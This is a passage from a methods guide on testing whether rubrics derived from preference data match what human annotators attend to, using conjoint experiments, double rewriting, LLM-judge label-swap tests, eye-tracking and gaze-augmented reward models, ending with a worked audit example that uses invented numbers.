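The correction can change conclusions about how groups differ. Suppose length has a true effect of 20 points in two groups of annotators, but one group repeats its choices 90% of the time and the other only 65%. The observed effects would be about 18 and 11 points. Without the correction, researchers might conclude that the less consistent group cares less about length.

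This correction may be too small for AI responses. None of Clayton and colleagues' 9,472 respondents reported noticing a repeated question, but most conjoint questions are tables of similar-looking attributes. An annotator may well recognise a text she read ten minutes earlier and repeat her answer from memory, which would make her look more reliable than she is. Some inconsistency may also be genuine indecision between two good responses. The uncorrected effects are better for predicting actual votes, since real voters will be just as inconsistent.

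### When rewriting changes more than one attribute

The main difficulty with text is that changing one attribute usually changes others. Adding sources makes a response longer, and a language model asked to add steps may also fix the grammar or make the tone more confident. The experiment then measures the combined effect of all these changes, as in the comparison between a chatbot and a human listener.

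Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose a partial remedy, which they developed for testing reward models. Their method rewrites each response twice. If a response has the attribute, a language model removes it and then puts it back. If it lacks the attribute, the model adds it and then takes it out. The analysis ignores the original and compares the two rewrites:

effect = score of the rewrite with the attribute − score of the rewrite without it.

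If the model corrects spelling every time it rewrites something, both rewrites will have correct spelling, and the correction will cancel out.

To test this, Reber and colleagues estimated how much beginning with a vowel changes a reward model's score for a film review, which should be not at all. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. One of these, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and corrected the typos without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the review to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave the correct estimate of zero. Across all the reviews, the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero however many typos they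 added, while the estimate from a single rewrite became less accurate as typos increased.

For leading reward models, simply comparing the scores of long and short responses made length look much more influential than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mostly a product of the simpler comparison. Their finding does not tell us whether people prefer longer responses, but the simpler comparison has the same weakness when the scores come from people.

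Researchers can apply the same idea to human choices by sending every version in a conjoint experiment through the rewriting model, including the version whose attributes match the original. This adds little to a study's cost. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have 25,000 reviews rewritten twice. However, annotators then judge only text that a model has polished, and they might react differently to the originals.

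The errors cancel only under certain conditions. Reber and colleagues prove that the method works if the unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and if their effect on the score doesn't depend on the attribute. Both conditions can fail. For example, a model may invent a source when it adds sources to a response but is unlikely to when it removes them. The estimated effect of citing sources would then include the effect of the invented source, however many times the model rewrote the response.

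Double rewriting also can't separate attributes that are linked by their meaning, such as length and informativeness. Researchers can treat the two as separate attributes and write four versions:

| | Fewer facts | More facts |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 100 words, 4 facts | 100 words, 8 facts |
| Longer | 200 words, 4 facts | 200 words, 8 facts |

"Is informative" describes annotators' choices better than "is longer" if they choose the versions with eight facts whatever their length, and worse if they choose the 200-word versions whatever the number of facts. As with existing pairs of this kind, annotators may reject the long response with few facts because of its padding. The experiment would then understate the appeal of length in ordinary responses, where the extra words usually add content. Using worked examples instead of repetition to lengthen responses would reduce the padding, but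 people may also like the examples themselves.

Researchers should also decide whether to measure the effect of adding an attribute or of removing it. Reber and colleagues found that the two can differ substantially. A developer considering whether to train a model to cite sources needs to know the effect of adding sources to responses that lack them. Responses that already cite sources may answer questions where people expect them, so removing those sources could lose far more votes than adding sources elsewhere would gain.

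### Odd combinations of attributes

Randomly assigning attributes can produce combinations that rarely occur in practice, such as slang with formal citations. If annotators find these responses strange, they may stop taking the task seriously or focus on whatever seems out of place.

Political scientists tested this worry in a laboratory with 147 people, who each chose one profile from each of 60 pairs of candidates and 60 pairs of immigrants. Some profiles were unusual, such as a female construction worker, while others made little sense, such as a medical doctor who had never studied beyond undergraduate college. In the condition with the most odd combinations, more than 70% of profiles contained at least one. Even so, the odd combinations had only small and inconsistent effects on where people looked and what they chose.

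Researchers therefore don't need to exclude a combination just because it is unusual. If they never pair formal citations with slang, they can't learn from the experiment how people would respond to the two together. But the finding comes from tables, where people seem to consider each attribute separately. In running text, an odd combination can make the whole response read badly. Researchers should exclude impossible combinations, such as numbered steps in a response with no list. For the rest, they can check whether the main effects change when they leave out the responses that blind readers found strangest.

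When some combinations of attributes are impossible, simply subtracting win rates can be misleading. Suppose only long responses can have steps. Responses without steps would then be shorter on average, so part of the effect of length would appear as an effect of steps. Researchers should instead compare long responses with steps to long responses without them.

### Language models as respondents

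Experiments with thousands of human judgments are expensive, and replacing the annotators with a language model would save money, but the model's choices may not match theirs. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) had models take 29 real preference tests, with 78 tasks in total, in which 2,073 people had chosen between visual designs such as app screens. The distribution of GPT-4.1's choices differed significantly from people's in 44% of the tasks, and its most popular design matched theirs in 53%. With GPT-5.2, the figures were 38% and 65%, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Giving the models detailed descriptions of the people they were imitating made little difference.

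The models usually spread their votes more evenly than people did, even where people had a clear favourite. Their explanations relied on generic qualities and too much praise. Newer models may do better, and models may judge text better than images.

Models do better when they have information about particular people. In *Your Reviews Replicate You*, Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026) built "digital twins" of Reddit users. When a twin had to choose between two products, it could look up what the user had written about the relevant attributes. They report that the twins predicted real users' preferences with 87.73% accuracy, and they used the twins in a conjoint experiment on computer monitors. People often write about the screens they like, but few have written about how many headings they want in an AI response. Accurate predictions also don't guarantee accurate estimates of each attribute's effect,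 for the same reason that a rubric can predict votes while naming the wrong quality.

Simulated annotators are most useful before the real experiment. Researchers can use them to find confusing instructions and rewrites that changed the meaning of a response, and can test the analysis on their choices. Simulated annotators can't confirm that people attend to a criterion, because they may favour the same qualities as the model that wrote the rubric, even if real annotators ignore those qualities.

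### Swapping cues to test LLM judges

Experiments are much easier when the goal is to measure a language model's choices rather than a person's. Researchers can show the model every version of a response from the same starting state, and collecting 9,800 judgments is no longer a serious obstacle.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* uses a related design that avoids rewriting altogether by changing only the labels on a fixed pair of texts. The judge compares two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by an older method that extracts sentences from the document. It does so under five conditions:

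| Condition | What the judge sees besides the summaries |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| Truth | Correct labels saying which kind of system wrote each summary |
| Flip | The same labels, swapped |
| Placebo | Credible-looking badges that carry no information |
| Reveal-after | Swapped labels first, then the correct ones |

Because the summaries stay the same, systematic differences from the blind condition must come from the labels. The study measures how far the judge's choices move towards the summary that the label favours:

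label-directed shift = share choosing the favoured summary with labels − share choosing it when blind,

with negative values set to zero. Setting them to zero has a drawback, because random variation will then produce a small positive shift on average even in a judge that ignores labels. Comparing two separate blind runs would show how large a shift to expect by chance.

The study also compares the judge's explanations when its choice stayed the same. If a judge prefers the same summary under both sets of labels but gives reasons that suit whichever label it sees, its explanations are a poor guide to its decisions. In a test on 1,000 summaries, labels and placebo badges substantially affected the judges. The judges became much less sensitive to these cues when they had to write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, and then score the summaries using only those notes.

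Label swapping can reveal whether a judge is influenced by information outside the text, but a criterion such as "gives concrete steps" concerns the text itself. Testing that requires rewritten responses. Researchers can give the judge the same pairs that people saw, along with the rubric, and calculate an AMCE for each attribute. This puts the rubric and the annotators on the same scale, which is hard to do with the rubric's written weights. In the worked example, the results might look like this:

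| Attribute | Effect on people's choices | Effect on the judge's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | 2 points | 20 points |
| Steps | 10 points | 12 points |
| Extra length | 16 points | 5 points |

The judge rewards steps about as much as people do, but it gives far more weight to sources and less to length. The rubric doesn't mention length, so the judge's 5-point preference for it can't come from an explicit criterion. Running the same pairs without the rubric would show whether the judge already had this preference or the rubric produced it indirectly. The rubric could do this if, for example, the judge gives more credit for sources and steps when the response is longer.

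## Tracking where people look while they judge

An experiment can show that annotators prefer responses with concrete steps, but not whether they read the steps or only noticed a tidy list. Eye-tracking can help answer this because it records where people look as they judge. It works best when each attribute has its own place on the screen, which is easy to arrange in a table but difficult in ordinary prose.

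### What an eye-tracker records

A typical laboratory eye-tracker shines infrared light on the eyes and uses the reflections to estimate, at least 60 times a second, which point on the screen a person is looking at. When people read, their eyes rest on one spot for roughly a fifth to a third of a second, which researchers call a *fixation*, then jump to another. People take in almost nothing during the jumps, so most analyses use only the fixations. Researchers divide the screen into *areas of interest*, such as the cells of a table or the words of a response, and add up the fixations in each.

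| Measure | What it counts | What a high value may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fixations | How often the eyes stop in an area | The area matters to the person, or is hard to understand |
| Total reading time | How long the eyes rest there altogether | The same |
| First fixation duration | How long the first stop on a word lasts | The word is long, rare or unexpected |
| Returns | Later visits to an area the person has already left | The person is checking something, or has forgotten or misunderstood it |
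| Switches | Movements between two options | The person is comparing them, or is unsure |

Most of these measures are ambiguous. An annotator may return to a sentence because it contains the fact she cares about most, or because she couldn't follow it the first time.

Gaze is good evidence of what an annotator looked at, weaker evidence of what she considered, and by itself almost no evidence of how much each thing counted in her judgment. If she spends three seconds on a sentence that cites a source, she has almost certainly seen the citation and probably thought about it, but her gaze alone can't show whether it affected her vote.

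### Attributes in separate table cells

In a table, an attribute such as price or age has its own cell, so researchers can check whether people look most at the attributes that most affect their choices. Political scientists did this in July 2019 with 122 people in a laboratory at Duke University. Each person made 120 choices between imaginary presidential candidates in a conjoint experiment with five, eight or eleven attributes. The researchers shuffled the attributes' order for each person in each block of 20 choices, so that no attribute got more attention overall just because it was near the top.

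Candidates' positions on gun control, taxing the wealthy and same-sex marriage had the largest effects on people's choices. People chose candidates who strongly opposed gun control about 45 percentage points less often than candidates who strongly supported it, and the effects of the other two positions were similar. These three attributes also received by far the most fixations. The candidate's party came fourth, and the order of the remaining attributes was less clear.

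Group averages can match even if gaze and choices are unrelated within individuals, so the researchers ranked the attributes separately for each person in each block, once by number of fixations and once by how much of the variation in that person's choices each attribute explained. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.32, and 81% of the correlations were positive. In 10,000 random shuffles of the rankings, the median was never that far from zero. Gaze and choices are therefore linked, but too weakly to rank one person's priorities by gaze alone. Some of the weakness is noise, since each ranking by choices came from only 20 choices and the less important attributes were often nearly tied.

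In the smallest tables, people viewed about 7 of 10 cells (71%). In the largest, which compared three candidates on eleven attributes, they viewed about 15 of 33 (45%). The effects of the attributes changed little. The effect of gun control, for example, was 52 points in the smallest tables and 46 in the largest. People seem to have skipped mainly the cells that mattered least to them.

*Eye tracking reveals processes that enable conjoint choices to become increasingly efficient* (Meißner, Musalem and Huber, 2016) reports three studies of consumer choices in which people became faster and more accurate with practice. As they practiced, they looked more at the attributes most likely to alter or confirm a decision, and gradually looked more at options that seemed promising.

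People tend to look more at important attributes, which supports using gaze as a sign of importance, but they also look more at promising options, which complicates it. An annotator who has begun to favour one response may read more of it, including its concrete steps, whether or not the steps are why she favours it. Experienced annotators may also look at less of each response than newcomers, so a gaze study should recruit people with about as much practice as those who labelled the data.

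### Attributes people look at without using

Economists call it *attribute non-attendance* when people ignore an attribute while making a choice. Economists can ask people what they ignored, infer it from their choices, or check where they looked. These methods often give different results.

*Visual Attention And Attribute Attendance In Multi‐Attribute Choice Experiments* compared what people said they had attended to with where they had looked. The two differed substantially, but each added information about people's preferences that the other lacked. Most people looked at most attributes most of the time, and only a minority consistently failed to look at an attribute.

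By contrast, a marketing study that inferred which attributes people ignored, mainly from their choices, found that most respondents ignored some. The two studies used different people and products, so their figures aren't directly comparable. One plausible explanation for the difference is that people often look at an attribute and then give it no weight.

People can also use an attribute that they barely look at. Van Loo, Nayga and colleagues studied choices between coffees with different sustainability labels. They counted an attribute as visually ignored if it received too few fixations, and tried several cut-offs. Some labels did not affect the choices of people who had visually ignored them. But at every cut-off, price still influenced the choices of people who appeared to have ignored it.

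This makes sense, because a price takes only a glance to read. Another study found that the amount of visual attention was less closely related to people's preferences when an attribute was easy to process. The length and formatting of an AI response are probably as easy to take in as a price. An annotator can see that one response is longer and has headings before reading either, so gaze is likely to understate the influence of these cues.

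People's reports of ignoring an attribute are also more reliable for some attributes than for others. In a study of choices between breast-screening programmes, people who said they had ignored the chance of detecting a cancer spent 40% less time looking at it than everyone else, which means they still looked at it for 60% as long. Those who said they had ignored the risk of unnecessary follow-up spent 25% less time on that. Reports of ignoring the cost seemed less reliable.

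### Finding a criterion in running text

A criterion such as "cites sources" applies to a fairly clear part of a response, the citations. "Is accurate" could apply to every factual sentence, "has a friendly tone" depends on word choice throughout, and a missing warning has no location.

Researchers can still test the criteria that have a location:

1. At least two coders receive the prompt, the response and the criterion, but not the votes or the gaze data. Each coder independently marks the words that bear on the criterion.
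2. The researchers compare the marks and set aside any criterion on which the coders often disagree.
3. They calculate the marked words' share of all words in the response and their share of the total reading time.
4. They divide one share by the other:

gaze ratio = share of reading time / share of words.

Suppose a response has 200 words, and the coders mark 20 of them as giving concrete steps. Annotators spend an average of 50 seconds reading the response, including 9 seconds on the marked words. These words make up 10% of the text and receive 18% of the reading time, so the ratio is 1.8. Annotators spend about 0.45 seconds on each marked word, nearly twice the 0.23 seconds they spend on each of the others.

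The highest possible ratio for a criterion is 1 divided by the share of words marked as relevant to it. For the concrete steps, the maximum is 10. If the coders mark 80% of the response as relevant to accuracy, the ratio for accuracy can't exceed 1.25, even if annotators read nothing else. A lower ratio for accuracy than for steps is therefore not evidence that annotators care less about accuracy.

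A ratio of 1.8 could also have little to do with the criterion:

- Long words take longer to read. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded 24 people reading chatbot-style responses and found a correlation of 0.43 between a word's length and its total reading time.
- Rare words also take longer, and concrete steps often contain them, such as the name of a software setting or a medicine.
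- People spend more time on some parts of the screen. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, showed two responses side by side and found that people looked most at the early parts. On the right they concentrated on the opening words, but on the left they looked more at the end of the first line and the start of the next few.
- People slow down or go back when a sentence is difficult, even if it doesn't matter to their choice.

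One way to deal with these problems is to have a comparison group read the same responses for another purpose, such as summarising them. Both groups then see the same words in the same positions, and only the task differs. If the comparison group spends 16% of its time on the steps, the annotators' 18% is only about 1.1 times as much, and most of their apparent interest in the steps comes from the text itself. If the comparison group spends 10%, the annotators' extra attention is probably related to judging.

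Researchers can also use a regression to adjust for word length, rarity and position. Difficulty is harder to adjust for, because annotators may work hardest to understand the passages they care about.

The eye tracker's accuracy limits how small an area of interest can be. An error of half a degree, a common upper limit in eye-tracking studies, is about 5 millimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away, which can be enough to assign a fixation to the wrong line of text. A study of preference pairs should therefore use large type and wide line spacing, and draw conclusions from whole phrases rather than single words. A drawback is that this layout may make the pairs easier to read than they would be in ordinary annotation.

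### People judging chatbot responses

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues took responses from OASST1, a crowdsourced dataset of conversations in which people wrote most of the assistant's replies as well as the prompts. They chose 360 prompts and the two most contrasting responses to each. Participants read and rated one response at a time, then chose between the two. The researchers treated each word as a separate area of interest. Participants never fixated on about half of the words, but readers can often recognise a short word while looking at its neighbour, so the lack of a fixation on a word is weak evidence that someone did not read it.

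Participants spent longer per word on rejected responses than on preferred ones. The difference was small, at 0.20 standard deviations, and similar in the 107 pairs on which participants' annotations were unanimous. Word length can't explain it, because preferred responses had longer words on average, which should have made them slower to read. People may have skimmed the preferred responses, which had many more words, or found the rejected ones harder to follow.

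The study also took the labels "preferred" and "rejected" from OASST1, not from the participants whose gaze was recorded, so it is evidence about how people read responses that others had rejected. The researchers released the gaze data for each word, so others could use coders' marks to test individual criteria on the same responses. Linking gaze to votes would also require the participants' own choices.

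Chang and colleagues collected a dataset of gaze under more natural conditions, using the own webcams of 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker picked a topic and asked at least three questions about it. In 695 tasks, two language models answered side by side and the worker chose between them. The researchers also recorded the mouse's position every tenth of a second.

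They then tested how well different kinds of information predicted the workers' choices:

| Information | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The text of the question and responses | about 55% |
| Gaze and text lengths | 61% |
| Mouse movements and text lengths | 63% |
| Gaze, mouse movements and text lengths | 64% |

Mouse movements predicted choices slightly better than gaze, probably in part because webcam tracking is imprecise. Long responses didn't fit in their boxes, so workers had to move the mouse over them to scroll, and the mouse followed their reading fairly closely. With short responses, mouse and eye movements were only weakly correlated, and the prediction relied more on gaze.

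The 64% may be slightly too high, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful measurements using all of their data, including the choices they later used for testing. Without this selection, accuracy was 61%. Both figures are higher than the accuracy of the text-based models. The most useful measurements included how long workers spent on each response, and workers who read further into a response were more likely to prefer it. But a worker could read to the end because the response was accurate, friendly or relevant to her question, so the accuracy figures don't show why she preferred it.

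### People judging AI-generated images

The clearest record of how people arrive at a choice comes from a study of images. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026), 30 people each made 60 choices. On every trial, a person saw a prompt and two AI-generated images, picked one without being told what to look for, and rated their confidence.

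People took 11 seconds on average to choose an image. They divided their gaze about evenly between the images until roughly the last second, when it moved towards the one they were about to choose. When they pressed the key, they were looking at that image about 80% of the time. Psychologists call this pattern the *gaze cascade*. The last image a person looked at predicted their choice with 76% accuracy, but the first did not predict it.

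When the researchers left out the last fixation, the remaining measures still predicted 67.6% of choices, though the differences in viewing were modest. People looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds and the other for 2.13, and returned to the chosen image 3.3 times and the other 2.9 times.

Gaze was also somewhat informative about confidence. People switched between the images 0.38 times a second when they had low confidence and 0.31 times a second when they had high confidence. The number of switches distinguished confident choices from less confident ones with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time. This could help researchers find unreliable labels, which matter for any test that relies on people's choices.

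The study treated each image as a single area of interest, so we can't tell whether people were looking at a distorted hand, the lighting or a detail from the prompt. Testing a criterion such as "matches the prompt" would have required marking the relevant parts of each image.

### Whether looking causes the preference

If annotators spend more time looking at concrete steps in the responses they choose, there are at least three possible explanations. Reading the steps may make them like the response. They may already like the response and therefore read more of it. Or a bold heading may draw their eyes to the steps and also lead them to choose the response, even if they don't care about the steps.

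Text makes it especially easy to mistake an effect of a preference for its cause. Suppose every response in a dataset ends with concrete steps. An annotator gives up on one response because its introduction annoys her, then reads the other to the end and chooses it. She spends more time on the steps in the response she chose only because she never reached them in the other. If many annotators did this, time spent looking at the steps would predict votes very well, even if the steps influenced nobody.

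The timing of gaze helps a little in separating looks that shape a preference from looks that result from it. The gaze cascade suggests that many of the final looks follow from a choice that is already forming, although Papadopoulos and colleagues cite earlier work in which gaze also influenced preferences. Researchers can leave out the last second or two before a decision, as well as any time annotators spend filling in the answer, which some of Chang and colleagues' measurements include. But even early gaze can result from a preference, because an annotator may prefer one response after reading its first sentence.

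Randomised experiments separate the explanations more reliably, and they can change either the text or where people look.

Researchers can randomly add steps to some responses and record gaze to find out whether the steps win votes and whether people read them. If steps raise a response's win rate by 10 points even though annotators hardly look at them, annotators may be reacting to the appearance of a list. Simply comparing annotators who read the steps with those who didn't could mislead, because reading wasn't randomly assigned and people who read the steps may already have liked the response more.

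Researchers can test whether looking at a passage affects people's judgments by keeping the responses the same and changing where people look. They could highlight the steps for half of the annotators and an equally long, unrelated passage in the same response for the others. Suppose highlighting the steps raises their share of reading time from 10% to 18%, and the response wins 54% of votes instead of 50%. The extra attention to the steps probably helped the response. Researchers would need about 2,450 independent votes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that 4-point difference. Highlighting may also suggest that a passage is important, so it is worth repeating the test with a less obvious method, such as revealing some passages slightly earlier than others.

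In a third design, half of the annotators pick the better response and the other half pick the worse one. If both groups end up looking at the response they are about to pick, those final looks are part of making a selection and don't indicate liking. If both groups look longer at the better response, liking is the more likely explanation. This design shows whether researchers can treat time spent looking at a response as a sign of approval, but it doesn't test any particular criterion.

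### Reward models that use predicted gaze

Some developers want to use gaze to improve reward models, whether or not it explains anyone's choices. Recording gaze for large preference datasets would be expensive, so most of this work uses a model that predicts how long people would look at each word from the text alone.

This line of work begins with GazeReward, which Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) tested on existing preference datasets in *Seeing Eye to AI*. A gaze-prediction model, trained on recordings of people reading ordinary text, estimates the reading time for each piece of the prompt and response. A small neural network converts these estimates into the same format as the reward model's representation of the text. The system then either adds the two or places them side by side. The reward model learns from human choices in the usual way.

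With Llama 3 8B as the base model, the best version raised accuracy from 65.5% to 71.5% on OASST1 and from 53.3% to 62.4% on HelpSteer2, another preference dataset. The annotators' gaze was not recorded while they judged these responses. The predicted reading times come entirely from text the reward model already has, so they can't contain new information about what a particular annotator looked at. They may still help by pointing the model towards long, rare or difficult words, which it would otherwise have to learn to identify from a few thousand examples.

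Predicted gaze can also differ from measured gaze. When Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues ran a gaze-prediction model on the responses from their own study, the predicted difference in reading time between preferred and rejected responses was smaller than the recorded one. In the unanimous pairs, it was no longer statistically significant.

Two papers extended the approach. *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling* (Galliamov, Titov and Pershin, 2025) used predicted gaze in the reward model and to divide a response's overall reward among its words. Training took fewer steps to reach similar or slightly better performance. *AlEYEgnment* (Bondar et al., 2025) used measured and predicted gaze to train models to recognise grammatical sentences. Accuracy improved, but judging whether a sentence is grammatical is a much narrower task than choosing which of two responses one prefers.

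A later version of GazeReward comes from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*. They start from the fact that readers see more than the word they are looking at. In English, people take in about 3 or 4 letters to the left of that point and 14 or 15 to the right. Lee and colleagues therefore spread each predicted reading time over the neighbouring tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model processes. Before scaling, the weight that a token at position i receives from a fixation at position j is

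exp(−(i − j)² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how far the reading time spreads. The model learns one value of σ for the left and another for the right. It then scales the weights so that the total reading time stays the same. In one setting, the average values were 0.80 for the left and 3.47 for the right. With those values, a token four places to the right gets about half as much weight as the fixated token, while a token two places to the left gets only about 4% as much.

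In that setting, accuracy on OASST1 rose from 69.2% with ordinary predicted gaze to 74.8%. Little of this gain seems to come from the resemblance to human reading. Spreading the reading time equally in both directions gave 74.2%, and the 0.6-point difference is well within the variation between training runs. On HelpSteer2, the model learned to spread reading time further to the left than to the right, the opposite of how people read English. Smoothing out errors in the predicted reading times may explain most of the improvement.

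The studies therefore differ in whether anyone's gaze was recorded:

| Work | Gaze | What the gaze helps to study or predict |
|---|---|---|
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Measured in a laboratory | The same people's choices between images |
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, OASST-ETC | Measured in a laboratory, with predictions for comparison | Responses that other people had preferred or rejected |
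| Chang and colleagues | Measured by webcam, along with mouse movements | The same people's choices between responses |
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, GazeReward | Predicted from the text | Choices in existing datasets |
| Galliamov and colleagues | Predicted from the text | Rewards for training language models |
| Bondar et al. | Measured and predicted | Whether sentences are grammatical |
| Lee and colleagues | Predicted from the text | Choices in existing datasets |

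Gaze can improve predictions of people's choices without validating a criterion. People look at what they are about to pick, whatever their reasons, so measured gaze can predict the choice. Predicted gaze can also improve a reward model because it describes the text in a form the model can easily use. Both can happen whether or not annotators care about sources, steps or tone.

Lee and colleagues' largest improvement was on UltraFeedback, where adding predicted human gaze raised accuracy from 65.7% to 74.2%. A language model supplied the ratings in that dataset, so predicted gaze improved predictions of judgments that involved no human gaze.

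## Combining the measures into a verdict and deciding how to use the rubric

No single test can settle whether annotators attend to a criterion, but several together can narrow down the answer. Researchers should reach a separate verdict on each criterion, because a rubric can include some criteria that annotators attend to and others that they don't.

| Evidence about the criterion | Verdict | What to check before accepting it |
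|---|---|---|
| Changing it changes people's choices, and they mention it | In use and known | Whether the rewriting changed anything else |
| Changing it changes people's choices, but they don't mention it | A hidden influence | Whether they describe it in other words, such as "clearer" for a response with headings |
| People mention it, but changing it has no effect | Probably a rationalisation | Whether the experiment could have detected an effect large enough to matter |
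| People look at it, but changing it has no effect | Read but not weighed | Whether they look at it just as long when reading for another purpose |
| People don't mention it, and changing it has no effect | Not in use | Whether the readers who checked the rewriting noticed the change |
| The responses never differed in it | Untested | Whether new responses could vary it |

A verdict of "no effect" has to mean that the experiment ruled out any effect large enough to matter, and that opposite preferences aren't cancelling each other out.

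### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a company has 8,000 preference pairs in which paid annotators compared answers to household-repair questions. A language model reads the pairs and writes a rubric with four criteria: the answer gives concrete steps, explains why the repair works, has a friendly tone, and is accurate. The company wants to know whether these criteria describe what its annotators attend to. The numbers in this example are invented.

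Before it sees any results, the company writes down five things:

- **The claim.** The verdicts will cover these annotators and household-repair questions, and nobody else.
- **The rival.** Length is not in the rubric, but it could explain the same votes, as it had the largest weight of any text feature in PRISM.
- **The smallest effect that matters.** The company chooses 5 percentage points of win rate. An attribute matters if its whole 95% interval lies beyond 5 points in either direction, and is too small to matter if the whole interval lies between −5 and 5. Anything else is undecided.
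- **What counts as reporting a criterion.** Annotators must mention it at least twice as often as the most common decoy.
- **When to stop.** The audit ends early if the criteria add nothing to length in predicting choices. Otherwise it ends when no remaining test could change what the company does with the rubric.

The company runs the cheapest tests first. A language model that can't see the votes rates every response on the four criteria, and human readers check a sample of its ratings. The two responses differ in accuracy in only 2% of pairs, so the company can't test that criterion with the existing labels. It then fits a regression to 6,000 pairs and predicts the choices in the other 2,000. Length alone predicts 60% of the choices, length and the four ratings together predict 66%, and a reward model predicts 70%. The 6-point gain from the ratings is larger than its margin of error of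 about 3 points, so the company continues the audit. Without a gain, it would have rejected the rubric as an explanation of these votes and skipped the later tests.

Next, two hundred survey annotators each judge ten pairs and explain every choice immediately, with both responses still on the screen. Coders match the explanations to the criteria and to decoys without knowing which are decoys. The most common decoy appears in 5% of explanations, so a criterion must appear in at least 10% to count as reported.

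Finally, the company runs an experiment like the earlier three-attribute example, but with 3,200 pairs. It randomly varies steps, explanations, tone and length, and blind readers confirm that the rewriting worked. The company leaves out accuracy because testing it would mean planting errors in repair advice and paying experts to check them. The margin of error on each effect is about 3 points, after allowing for annotators who judge several pairs.

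| Criterion | Share of explanations that mention it | Effect on win rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives concrete steps | 31% | 9 points (6 to 12) | In use and known |
| Explains why the repair works | 22% | 1 point (−2 to 4) | Probably a rationalisation |
| Has a friendly tone | 6% | 4 points (1 to 7) | Undecided |
| Is accurate | 26% | Not measured | Untested |
| Is 100 words longer (not in the rubric) | 3% | 12 points (9 to 15) | Hidden influence |

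The verdict on explanations depends on the size of the experiment. With 400 pairs, the interval would have run from about −6 to 8 points, and the company could not have told a rationalisation from a real preference. Because the experiment varied explanations and length separately, it also suggests that annotators may credit the explanation for a preference that comes from length, since ordinary answers that explain a repair are longer.

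Annotators often mention accuracy, even though the answers they compare rarely differ in accuracy. They may be judging it by some other cue, such as a confident tone. The company can't tell from these comparisons how annotators would react to a wrong answer.

The audit ends here with friendly tone still undecided, because the company wants friendly answers either way. Eye-tracking could show whether annotators never read the explanations or read them and gave them no weight, but the company skips it because it would treat the criterion the same way in both cases.

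The company should report the whole table rather than a summary such as "one criterion in four confirmed", which would count an untested criterion as a failure. It should also describe what the rubric omits, including length. The reward model's 4-point lead over the regression suggests that the annotators also respond to something else that is missing from the rubric and that the company has not identified.

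### When the results disagree

A survey and an experiment can give different results without either being wrong. If annotators mention explanations but explanations don't affect which answers they choose, the survey is better evidence of what they had in mind, and the experiment of what influenced their choices.

When two estimates of the same effect disagree, the cause needs investigating. Suppose a regression on the existing labels gives friendly tone a large weight, but the experiment finds almost no effect. The friendly answers in the existing data may have been better in some way that nobody measured. Or the rewriting may have made answers only slightly friendlier, while ordinary answers vary a lot in friendliness. Blinded readers can rate both sets of answers for friendliness, and if the experimental versions differ much less, the company should rewrite them and repeat that part of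 the experiment.

Some preferences may have no stable explanation. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that when responses have both strengths and weaknesses, annotators construct a judgment from whichever dimension stands out. Asking for reasons or using a bold heading could then change which dimension that is. To check for this, researchers can show people the same pairs again some days later. If many reverse their choices and give new reasons, the report should say that their priorities depend on what catches their attention.

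A verdict about a group may also be wrong about many of its members. In the Community Alignment dataset, where most annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, Movva and colleagues found that this preference varied between people almost twice as much as any other. When they gave each annotator a personal weight for this feature, based on up to 16 of that person's conversations, predictions of the person's other choices improved slightly but reliably. A company can therefore report both the average and its spread, and make claims about individuals only for the few features on which it has enough data from each person.

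Effects can also change direction between tasks. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes raised a response's win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), validating the user often helps a response win in Arena and HH-RLHF but often hurts its chances in Community Alignment. These datasets differ in their annotators, instructions, responses and tasks, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of the task. Researchers can isolate it by giving the same annotators a random mix of task types and estimating each effect separately for each type.

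A mathematical result also supports limiting a verdict to particular tasks. Chen and colleagues describe a proof that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some true standard of quality that the list doesn't predict at all. No single fixed rubric can therefore work for every possible standard. The proof concerns the worst case, so it can't be used to predict how a company's rubric will do on a given task.

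### What each budget can support

| Budget | What the company can do | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing labels only | Rate the responses blind and predict held-out choices | "These criteria predict our annotators' choices better than length alone" | "These criteria influenced the choices" |
| A survey | Collect new choices, with reasons given during or straight after each one | "Our annotators have these criteria in mind when they choose" | "Qualities they don't mention have no influence" |
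| A randomised experiment | Collect choices between controlled versions of responses | "Adding this quality wins votes from these people on these prompts" | "Each annotator uses this criterion", or "annotators know they use it" |

The stages build on one another. An experiment without a survey can establish that longer responses win more votes, but not whether the influence of length is hidden. A company that can collect only one kind of evidence should choose it based on the decision it faces. Existing labels are enough to show what a reward model might learn from the data. If the company wants to know how many votes its chatbot would gain by giving more steps, it needs the experiment.

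### Leaving an influence out on purpose

A developer might object that much of this work is unnecessary, because a training rubric shouldn't copy everything people respond to. Annotators may reward padding and penalize justified refusals, and few developers want a model that caters to either preference.

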